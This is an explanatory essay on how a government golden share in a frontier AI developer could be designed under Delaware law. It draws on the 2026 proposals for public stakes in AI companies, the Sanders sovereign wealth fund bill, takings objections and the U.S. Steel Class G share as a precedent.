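# Designing a Government Special Share in a Frontier AI Developer

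## What a government special share is and what it would attach to

A government special share, usually called a golden share, lets a state veto certain named decisions of a company, however little of the company it owns. These shares became prominent in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling off utilities, telecoms operators and defence firms and often kept a single share with the power to block a merger or a change in the company's structure. Other European governments soon did the same, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing by the European Corporate Governance Institute.

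Britain still has golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, as Hult reported in *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (2025). Chinese state bodies hold "special management shares", which are small stakes with authority over key decisions. They hold them in technology firms such as the microblogging service Weibo and the livestreaming platform Kuaishou, and reportedly in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The United States had hardly used the device before 2025, when it took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer.

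The same device could attach to a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. American proposals in 2026 have mostly concerned ownership. OpenAI may give the government a 5% stake, as Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring half the equity of the leading firms, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. A special share need not include any claim on profits. It consists of a list of things the company may not do without consent and a public office, called the holder, that gives or refuses consent.

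### Compared with a stake, a board seat, a regulation and a contract

An ordinary stake gives its holder a claim on profits and, usually, votes in proportion to its size, so a small stake can rarely block a decision. The US government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel amounts to 9.9% of the company. It comes with no board seat, and the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* by the Washington think tank CSIS. On paper, one well-drafted special share would give the government more power to block an Intel decision than its current stake does.

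A director sees nearly everything important in a company but usually has only one vote among many. Under section 141(d), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a charter may let one class of stock elect its own directors and may give those directors extra votes. But directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so it would be awkward for a government's director to refuse a profitable sale on national security grounds. A government with a shareholder veto would be freer to refuse, but without a board seat it might know only what the charter required the company to tell it.

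A special share binds a single company through its constitution, whereas a regulation binds every company within its scope through licences, orders and fines. Each can partly substitute for the other. ECGI describes research by the political scientist Benjamin Werner on how European states reacted after EU judges ruled against their golden shares. Britain gave up its golden shares in water and electricity, where sector regulators already had effective oversight, while Germany and Italy had no comparable fallback and resisted for years. The less a country's AI law covers, the more its government would have to rely on a special share.

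The instrument most like a special share is a contract in which the company promises to ask before acting. A Delaware case shows why it can matter whether such a promise is in a contract or in the charter. In 2014, the day before his investment bank's shares began trading, Ken Moelis had the company sign an agreement that required its board to get his written consent for eighteen categories of action. A pension fund later sued. Writing for Delaware's Court of Chancery in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) ruled that the consent requirements restricted the board so much that they violated the corporation statute. Laster added that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter, through new preferred stock that "could consist of a single golden share."

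The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2026 because the fund had waited nine years to sue. The judges treated the agreement as voidable, so delay could bar a challenge to it, because the charter could lawfully have contained the same terms, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). By then the legislature had also amended the statute to authorise such agreements. A state could therefore probably get its vetoes by contract today. Putting them in the charter would still be more secure, because the charter limits what the company has authority to do, and because Delaware protects the rights of a class of stock in ways it does not protect a side agreement.

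### Writing the share into a Delaware charter

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what rights their shares can carry. The board runs the company unless the state's corporation statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state. Section 151(a) of the statute allows a class of stock to carry full, limited or no voting rights, along with "special rights" set out in the charter. The government's vetoes would be written into the charter as special rights.

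An existing company could create the share by amending its charter, which takes a board resolution and then approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. If the charter already lets the board issue preferred stock on terms it chooses (blank-check authority), the board can act more quickly by passing a resolution and filing a certificate of designations, which becomes part of the charter without a shareholder vote. The state need not pay much for the share, since a board may accept cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation" in exchange for stock.

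Under section 151(a), a class's rights may depend on facts outside the charter, including a determination by "any person or body", provided the charter states clearly how those facts operate. The charter could therefore require consent before the company releases any model that a named testing agency has judged to be over a stated threshold. Its drafters would not have to write a definition of a dangerous model that still works in twenty years.

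The class vote, a rule that the rights of one class cannot change without that class's consent, prevents the other shareholders from later deleting the share. Section 242(b)(2), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, gives each class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely alter its powers or special rights, even if the charter doesn't provide for one. If the class consists of one share, the owners of all the other stock cannot outvote its holder on such an amendment.

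That protection covers only what the charter expresses. Holders of non-voting stock in Snap and Fox claimed the right to a class vote on an amendment that took away their ability to sue officers for carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz, 2024) that they had no separate vote, because the right to sue was not a special power of their class. A state that wants a veto over the export of a model must therefore write that veto into the charter, since a general understanding that the share exists to protect national security would not create one. The board may also enlarge a series of stock unless the founding resolution provides otherwise, and two new special shares held by the board's allies would outvote the state's one.

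Mergers create the largest gap in a shareholder's charter protections. In 1998 Avatex proposed to merge into its own shell subsidiary, which would have eliminated its charter and converted its preferred stock into common stock. Veasey held in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) that the preferred holders could vote on the merger only because their charter terms covered changes made "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Nine years earlier, preferred holders at Warner Communications had lost a similar dispute because their terms lacked those words.

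To hold, a special share would have to name mergers, conversions, new parent companies and subsidiaries, and drafters still leave such gaps. The charter of Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation, which would replace the whole charter. Fioravanti (2024) held in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* that a simple majority was enough because the article did not mention conversions. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. Fioravanti also describes how UPS placed a new parent company, with a different charter, above the old one in 1999 without triggering the old charter's higher vote. An AI company could do the same, or move its research into a subsidiary.

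### Blocking without commanding

A veto lets the holder of a special share block the company's actions but not require them. The holder could refuse consent to a sale of the company, for example, but could not order it to spend more on security, test a model for longer or lend its engineers to the army.

The power to block can still matter a lot. In the British water and electricity industries, golden shares capped any investor's votes at 15%. Buyers acquired all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years of the caps expiring, according to a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera that ECGI summarises. Some of those takeovers might have come later anyway, but the timing suggests the shares had been holding buyers off.

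With enough vetoes, though, a holder can seem to be running the company. Moelis's company argued that he had only vetoes and that the board kept its powers. Laster answered that "the power to review is the power to decide", because directors who need consent for almost everything end up proposing options for someone else to approve. A holder can also bargain, consenting to a merger in return for a favour outside its listed rights. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly that governments with golden shares consistently intervene and put politics above commercial and technical judgment. "Consistently" is too strong, since the EU's highest court held in the Volkswagen cases that special rights restrict investment even when a state doesn't use them. The court would have had little reason to decide this if states always used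 them. Bargaining is still a concern, and a reason to keep the list of vetoes short and each veto narrow.

Timing also limits a veto. The natural remedy for a breach of the charter is a court order stopping the act, and Delaware's judges can rule quickly. The Trade Desk shareholder sued on October 4, 2024 and had a ruling on November 6, eight days before the shareholders were due to vote. That is fast enough to stop a merger or a conversion, which the company must announce in advance, but far too slow to stop a file transfer.

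### What a frontier developer has that a state might guard

The file would hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it. A frontier model's weights are very expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing, and a court order cannot reliably recover a copy once it has left the country.

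The other things that make such a company valuable are harder to move or define. Its researchers know how to build the next model, and they can resign. Its training methods (the choice of data, the recipes, the record of what failed) exist partly as code and partly in those researchers' heads. Its computing power is in data centres that often belong to someone else. The company also decides when to release a model, to whom and in what form. If it offers the model as an online service, the weights stay on machines it can switch off, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes them.

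A special share gives its holder control over these things only through the company's own decisions. The holder can block the company from selling or licensing its weights or selling its research division, but can't prevent someone from stealing the weights or fifty researchers from leaving for a rival in the same month. Within that limit, four triggers cover most of what a state would want to stop. A trigger is an event or decision that the company may not complete without the holder's consent.

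- Change of control: a transaction or arrangement after which a different person can direct the company.
- Transfer of weights abroad: a sale, licence or hosting arrangement that puts a copy of a model's weights in another country or in foreign hands.
- Deployment of dangerous capabilities: the release of a model that could, for instance, give serious help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid.
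- Relocation: a move of the company's legal seat, headquarters or main research operations to another country.

Company lawyers are familiar with changes of control and moves of the legal seat. These usually need a board resolution, a filing or a shareholder vote, and a veto can attach to that step. Deployment and the transfer of weights, by contrast, are everyday operating decisions. A developer may release many model updates a year and run them in data centres on several continents, so a loosely worded trigger would either cover all of that activity or leave the company to judge what counts.

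### Who already holds power, and why owning is not controlling

A special share would give the state a veto in a company over which others already have some control. Founders often keep control through stock with extra votes. Snap's publicly traded shares carry no votes while its untraded Class C shares carry ten each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar structure. A nonprofit foundation appoints directors at OpenAI, and a trust does so at Anthropic. Large investors negotiate their own consent rights, usually attached to preferred stock. Cloud suppliers own many of the machines that train and run the models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google both supply these companies and invest in them.

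Different parties can therefore own AI and control it. Within the company, a shareholder may be entitled to a large part of the profits but have no vote, while a founder or a trust with a small economic interest picks the board. Outside the company, a data centre operator or a foreign licensee with a copy of the weights may be able to run the model without owning any shares. A government with 5% of OpenAI would receive its part of the gains but might be unable to stop any release, whereas one special share could let it stop the releases covered by the share's triggers even if it received none of the gains.

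A financial stake and a veto can also conflict. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. An official who can veto dangerous deployments has a reason to approve them if the treasury profits from each one. A special share with no economic value would not create that incentive.

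## The 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In June and July 2026, President Trump, Senator Sanders and OpenAI each suggested a way for the American public to own part of the companies building AI. Most of the discussion was about money. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms would redistribute AI's gains and which would strengthen public oversight.

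### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's "partnership"

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants all other leading American developers to put 5% of their shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

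A 5% stake would not let the government block company decisions, and reports of the offer mention no veto or board seat. The government might not cast the votes itself, since one idea is to put the shares into investment accounts for American households.

The offer came days after the US government had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without owning any shares in the company. The White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

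On June 5, Trump told reporters about public stakes, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The stakes under discussion were voluntary, and the White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). What the stakes would let the government block is therefore unknown. On June 2, Trump had signed an order asking, but not requiring, developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

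### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders introduced the most detailed proposal, S. 4825, on June 18. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is formally an excise tax that companies would pay in stock. It would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve. Chipmakers, data centre operators and robot manufacturers would owe the tax even if they don't train models.

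A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so Google and Meta would have to spin off their AI divisions. The separated company could not be "held by" an entity in any other business. The bill does not define "held", but if a minority stake counts, Microsoft would have to give up its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google theirs in Anthropic.

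The bill would require each company to issue enough new stock for the Treasury to own half of it. The company could not hand over existing shares instead. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury, bringing the total to 200. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

The company would owe the tax again whenever it issued more stock. If it later gave its employees 20 shares, it would owe the Treasury another 20, so the government's half would never shrink. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra stock as a penalty to raise the government's holding to at least 60%.

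With exactly 50%, the government could block any measure that needs a majority of the outstanding votes, including a merger, a charter amendment or a conversion into a foreign company, but it could not pass one alone. No buyer could acquire a majority while the government kept its half. At 60%, the government could also pass these measures.

No provision in the bill takes effect when a company releases a dangerous model or transfers its weights abroad. Neither action normally needs a shareholder vote, so the government would have to influence those decisions through the board.

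### Half of every class

The new stock would have to match the existing stock class by class. For example, a company might have 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founder's shares with ten votes each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes and controls the company. After the tax, there are 180 ordinary shares and 20 founder's shares, with 380 votes in total. The founder still has 100 votes, now about 26% of the total, and the government has 190, or half.

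This rule would also split the votes in a class of shares that exists only for governance. Suppose a trust owns the only share of a class that elects most of the directors. The company would have to create a second share and give it to the Treasury. Neither owner could then win a class vote without the other, so the government could stop the trust from appointing a director but could not install its own choice. The trust could not block the new share, because the bill overrides any charter limit on the number of shares and any approval the charter requires for issuing them.

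For a corporation, though, the tax covers only stock, so an investor with contractual consent rights, like those Ken Moelis had at his bank, would keep all of those rights.

### The commission and its directors

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury, would cast the government's votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. Five of the seats have set qualifications:

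- a representative of labour;
- an experienced manager of a pension fund, endowment or similar fund;
- someone who has developed, deployed or governed AI systems;
- a specialist in privacy and data protection;
- a representative of public safety or national security.

No more than four members could belong to one party. Each would serve five years, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own any interest in an AI company the tax covers, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. A state could use much of this design for the holder of a special share.

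The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. National security is not one of these goals, so the commission would have to justify blocking a sale to a foreign buyer on other grounds, probably public safety.

The commission would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes the senator as speaking of "equal representation on each company's board". The bill's wording could give the government more than equal representation, because many small shareholders in a listed company never vote, so an owner of half the voting stock would usually win every contested seat.

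The U.S. Senate bill would settle the conflict of duties that a government's director ordinarily faces. It would make advancing the commission's goals a proper purpose for the commission's directors, even if this hurt the company's finances and regardless of the charter or state law. Nobody could sue those directors, or challenge a board decision, on the ground that they had advanced the goals. They could then hold back a model or keep its weights in the country, provided the decision came to the board and they had the votes. If a manager could approve copying the weights to an overseas data centre without asking the board, the government's directors might learn of it afterwards.

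The bill would also forbid the commission to use its votes in competing companies with the purpose or effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals. It compares the arrangement to interlocking directorates, which section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, forbids. The objection is a good one. Suppose the commission voted in the same week to hold back models at OpenAI and Anthropic because both could help someone design a pathogen. It would be pursuing public safety, as the bill requires, but arguably also coordinating two rivals' release schedules.

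The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. It would also have to publish an annual report on the main positions its directors took, leaving out confidential company information. These disclosures would create a public record, unlike a private phone call in which an official asks a company to delay a model.

### Proposals for a veto alone

Nobody appears to have published a full draft of a veto-only share for an AI developer. The closest work is *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), in which a University of Michigan tax law professor argues for such a share. He traces the Sanders bill to the professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed that large AI firms pay a tax in stock carrying limited governance powers. Avi-Yonah thinks limited powers would waste what he sees as the plan's main advantage, regulatory control. He wants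 the government to hold a golden share in the leading AI firms, as Britain did in its privatised utilities.

He does not list triggers or name a holder. One use he considers is forcing a company to pay a dividend, which a veto cannot do. He describes how a public stake might shrink to a veto over time. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a government that wanted cash would have to sell its shares and might end up with only the golden share. To avoid this, the Sanders bill provides that no payout shall require a sale, but it does not specify where the cash would come from if the companies paid no dividends.

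By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Washington had taken a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or another frontier developer. S. 4825 went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists no further action. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before any proposal for a public stake was carried out. The government had been buying into other industries quickly. By mid-November it owned equity in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

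### Takings, Congress and shareholder suits

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that S. 4825 plainly does this. Stock is property, and in *Loretto v. Teleprompter* the Supreme Court found a taking over something much smaller, a piece of roof that a building's owner had to give up for a cable box. Somin adds that calling the transfer a tax doesn't make it any less a taking, since a government could then take a house and call that a tax payable in land rights. The Congressional Research Service was more guarded about the bill, noting only that companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality".

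Defenders of the bill can answer that no shareholder would lose a share. Each would own a smaller part of the company, as happens whenever a company issues stock, and Congress has broad power to tax. Avi-Yonah also recounts the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government a partner in every profitable corporation, so it could own 21% of the stock instead of collecting the tax.

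A tax on profits, however, gives the government no votes. The strongest part of Somin's case is his point that control is one of the main elements of property and that Sanders openly wants it. A stake without votes would look more like a tax but wouldn't let the government block anything. If Congress imposed a veto without taking an economic stake, it could hardly call the veto a tax and would have to defend it as regulation.

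If the government lost in court, it would owe about $426 billion for half of OpenAI at the company's March valuation. For a veto, it would presumably owe the amount by which the veto reduced the value of the shares, which would probably be far less if the list of triggers were short.

A stake or veto is legally safer if the company agrees to it, as U.S. Steel's owners did. Somin considers Trump's negotiated deals "less obviously unconstitutional", though open to other objections. Others doubt how voluntary such deals are. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) applies the takings argument to bargains too, because a company should not have to trade part of itself for a policy decision. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the government also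 controls federal contracts, antitrust cases and data centre policy, so a company would not be negotiating on market terms.

An agency needs legal authority to own a company's shares, even if the company consents. Axios reported that the government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and that a deal with the AI labs would probably need its own act of Congress. Placing the shares in a new or existing government-affiliated body might avoid this requirement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration has acquired other stakes under the Defense Production Act and by converting federal loans into equity, according to American Action Forum. Loan conversion would only work for a developer that has a federal loan.

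Even the Intel deal is in dispute. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argues that it was illegal, and Intel shareholders have sued. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, such suits may limit what some agencies can do, while others have found strong legal footing for taking ownership rights in exchange for financial help. The Council reported in a separate article that Congress was considering amending the Defense Production Act to formally let the president take equity stakes. A veto-only share would cost the Treasury nothing, but some office would still need legal authority to hold it and to refuse consent.

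A developer's investors could also sue its directors. If OpenAI's board gave away $42.6 billion of stock for nothing, shareholders could argue that it had wasted the company's assets, and the directors would have to name some benefit the company got in exchange. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to gain favour with the administration. That favour might be worth $42.6 billion to a company waiting for permission to release its models, but few directors would want to defend the gift that way. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so their boards could more easily argue that the public's gain counts.

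A veto would be easier to defend if the company got something specific for it, such as clearance for a merger. Shareholders would give up no profits, though they might lose the premium that a blocked buyer would have paid. Either gift would be harder to challenge if shareholders approved it first. A board would be more exposed to a challenge if it created the share alone, using its authority to issue preferred stock.

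### An owner that also regulates

Critics on the left and the right object that a government would profit from the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sanders and Schneier give the example of the chipmaker Nvidia. If its value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too, and they expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy.

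The sums in S. 4825 would make that temptation strong. Sanders expects a fund of $7 trillion, and the bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion at that size. A commission that blocked a profitable model would reduce the money available for payments to households. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

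Sanders and Schneier would separate the two aims, raising money by taxing AI and influencing the technology through publicly run models that private companies have to compete with. Their example is Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions, though they concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models. Some conflict would remain under a tax, because a government that relies on AI revenue also has a reason to keep the industry growing. But a tax would not give officials votes in the companies or a portfolio that loses value the day they block a model release.

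Thomson Reuters quotes Tad DeHaven of Cato on the government's other dealings with companies: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." He and Huddleston worry that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the government's shares, or that a procurement office might favour a company the government partly owns. The trade association NetChoice predicts in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* that officials would write burdensome safety rules to protect the leading labs from new competitors. DeHaven and Huddleston fear lax enforcement while NetChoice fears heavy rules, but both would favour the companies in which the government had invested.

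R Street warns against golden shares, but its historical cases involve substantial state ownership. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, and used the extra votes to defeat a resolution that would have kept one vote per share. At Airbus, French and German leaders negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs after the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's holding in Deutsche Telekom. A special share limited to named triggers would have given France no say in the Renault vote unless those triggers included changes to voting rights.

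Supporters of public stakes have answered some of these objections. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than Trump's deals, and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. That would help against officials who enrich themselves, but not against treasury officials who want the shares to rise for the government's benefit. The American Prospect (2026) argues more broadly that industries that earn huge revenues and are essential to public life should qualify for co-ownership, as utilities and transport often do. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits of public equity.

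Avi-Yonah sees a pressure in the other direction because voters may blame a government that part-owns an AI company for any serious harm the company does. He thinks this could deter politicians from investing. It could also make them more cautious after investing, though a disaster might never happen and the government would receive a dividend every year.

A veto with no claim on profits avoids the financial objection but still raises the fear of censorship. NetChoice and Cato warn that a government with a stake in the labs could influence their models' output. Huddleston and DeHaven point to the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet military demands. An official with a veto over every release could demand similar changes before consenting. Drafters could make this harder by tying the deployment trigger to an agency's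 test results and excluding political views in a model's output from the grounds for refusal.

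## The US government's share in U.S. Steel

The US government's only existing special share dates from June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The share's main terms are in a public charter.

### How the share came about

In December 2023 Nippon offered $55 a share, 40% above the market price and nearly 60% above an earlier bid by an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale the following April. The United Steelworkers union, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed it, according to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026).

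The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for threats to national security, also had to examine the sale. Its members found a threat but disagreed about how to deal with it, so they referred the case to President Biden, who blocked the sale on January 3, 2025. The companies sued. Japan's prime minister and Republicans in Congress lobbied Trump, who ordered a new review in April.

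Trump's order of June 13, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel Corporation* (White House), kept Biden's prohibition but allowed the sale if the companies signed a national security agreement by the closing date and complied with it afterwards. Such an agreement is a contract with the US government that sets the conditions under which a reviewed foreign acquisition can proceed. Nippon completed the purchase on June 18. Paoli (2025) puts it at $14.1 billion.

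No president had previously reopened a CFIUS review that a predecessor had closed, and CFIUS had apparently never required a perpetual golden share, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. Nippon also promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, to put American citizens on its board and in key management jobs, and not to interfere when the company sought trade measures against imports. The full agreement is confidential.

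### What the charter forbids

The share is a single share of Class G preferred stock (the G stands for gold). The government cannot sell or transfer it and receives no economic benefit from it, according to media reports summarised by the law firm Cravath. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reproduces the list of vetoes from the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. Without written consent, the company may not:

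- amend its charter, except as the national security agreement provides;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal seat out of the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the scheduled capital investments, provided it gets the necessary permits quickly;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before June 18, 2027, or any other production site before June 18, 2035, apart from temporary idling and events outside its control;
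- fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published steel index;
- accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans from state lenders and for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 18, 2030;
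- materially change where it gets raw materials and steel for its American operations, unless it intends the change to benefit the company or its customers.

The salary clause only stops pay cuts, so Techdirt overstates it in describing this list as giving Trump a veto over executive pay. The sourcing clause is weaker than it looks, because a company can nearly always claim that it changed suppliers for its own or its customers' benefit.

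A veto over sending jobs abroad is missing from this list, although other accounts of the terms include one. The Harvard Law Review lists it among the government's rights, citing the companies' announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also included it in the terms he posted on social media, under which the company could not "transfer production or jobs outside the United States" without Trump's consent (Fortune, 2025). The clauses on plants, investment and sourcing would stop many such moves, but they might not stop U.S. Steel from expanding overseas while letting its American workforce shrink through retirements. The confidential agreement may contain the missing promise, in which case the government could enforce it as a contract. The charter has also changed since June, and by November a sixth restated version had the consent powers in a different article.

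The drafters avoided the mistake that led Warner's preferred shareholders to lose their vote. The vetoes apply whether the company acts directly or "indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", and any act taken without the required consent is void from the start. This remedy works well against a merger or a charter amendment, which exist only in law, but is less useful against a physical change, such as a company letting a furnace go cold.

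The list doesn't include a veto over the resale of U.S. Steel. Nippon could sell all its stock to another company without U.S. Steel taking any action on the list, though the confidential agreement may restrict such a sale and a foreign buyer would face its own CFIUS review. With an AI developer, a government would probably ask first for a veto over a change of control.

Several of the vetoes also work as commands. A company that may not "reduce, waive or delay" an $11 billion programme has to spend the money, and one that may not "fail to follow" a recommendation has to follow it. The holder of a special share can usually block a company's decisions but not direct them. That limit depends on the drafting, because if the charter sets a baseline and requires consent for falling below it, the holder can compel the company to act.

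Lutnick called the share perpetual, and the charter gives it no end date. But the Granite City veto expires in 2027, the salary veto in 2030 and the veto over other plants in 2035.

### Who gives consent

While Trump is president, consent must come from him or a person he designates. At any other time, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the agreement. *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (Associated Press, 2025) points out that the charter names Donald J. Trump, although the White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs "to whoever the president is". The next president will have no personal veto but will appoint the secretaries who run both departments.

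In a November 2025 letter to the company's general counsel, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds the share. He delegated the consent power to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade. He also used the share's other right, to appoint one director, and chose David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator. Both men keep these roles as long as they remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise.

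The Associated Press and the Harvard Law Review both call this director "independent". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he works for the department whose under secretary decides on consent. This helps the government because he can learn of a plan before the company asks permission for it, but it also makes it harder to tell whether he is advising the company as a director or supervising it as an official.

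### Granite City

The government first used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where about 800 people stood to lose their jobs. It planned to move the work to Gary, Indiana, around November and continue slab operations near Pittsburgh, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel decides to keep Granite City Works operating*. Lutnick passed on a warning from Trump about the golden share, and the company reversed its decision.

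The Harvard Law Review treats this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House said it had blocked the idling "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as TTNews reported. A formal refusal might have raised the question of whether the charter's wording required consent for the plan, because the charter allows temporary idling and the company had spoken of optimising its operations. The threat stopped the plan without anyone settling that question.

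It is hard to know how much the share contributed to this outcome. A president who had approved the takeover on the promise of protecting American steel could have put heavy pressure on Nippon without it. But the charter named Granite City and gave a date, so the company could not easily argue that the president had no say. From June 18, 2027, the company can close the plant without the president's consent.

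No second formal veto had come to light by early December 2026, but the share affected the union's wage talks that year. The law professor Alvin Velazquez explains in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, that the share gave the Steelworkers some job protection they would normally have had to bargain for. He called it a "wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions. The company may still move work to non-union plants inside the United States, which is the union's main fear. Other labour experts thought the company might resist higher wages because it could no longer freely adjust its investments. On November 19, U.S. Steel (2026) announced a tentative four-year agreement covering about 11,200 workers.

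### Section 721 and the *Ralls* case

The government's authority came from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The section applies only if a foreign buyer is acquiring an American business. If CFIUS finds that the acquisition threatens national security, it may "negotiate, enter into or impose" conditions to reduce the threat, or refer the case to the president, who may suspend or prohibit the deal.

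To prohibit a deal, a president must find credible evidence that the buyer might take action that threatens national security. The president must also find that other laws, apart from an emergency powers statute, do not give enough authority to deal with the threat. Biden made both findings when he blocked the sale. Trump reaffirmed them in the June order but found that the agreement would adequately reduce the threat, so he allowed the sale with conditions.

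Courts may not review a president's findings under section 721, but they may review the terms of an agreement. The agreement must resolve the security concerns the acquisition poses and allow effective monitoring. According to the Harvard Law Review, this leaves little room for a challenge, because the executive branch defines the concern a court would measure the terms against.

Courts can still hear at least some constitutional claims. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the government's argument that every presidential action under the section was beyond review. It held that an affected company must at least be told of the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence. A company that wins on this ground gets a fairer procedure, but the president can then reach the same decision. It is unsettled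 whether *Ralls* also allows claims that a condition violates a substantive right, such as free speech.

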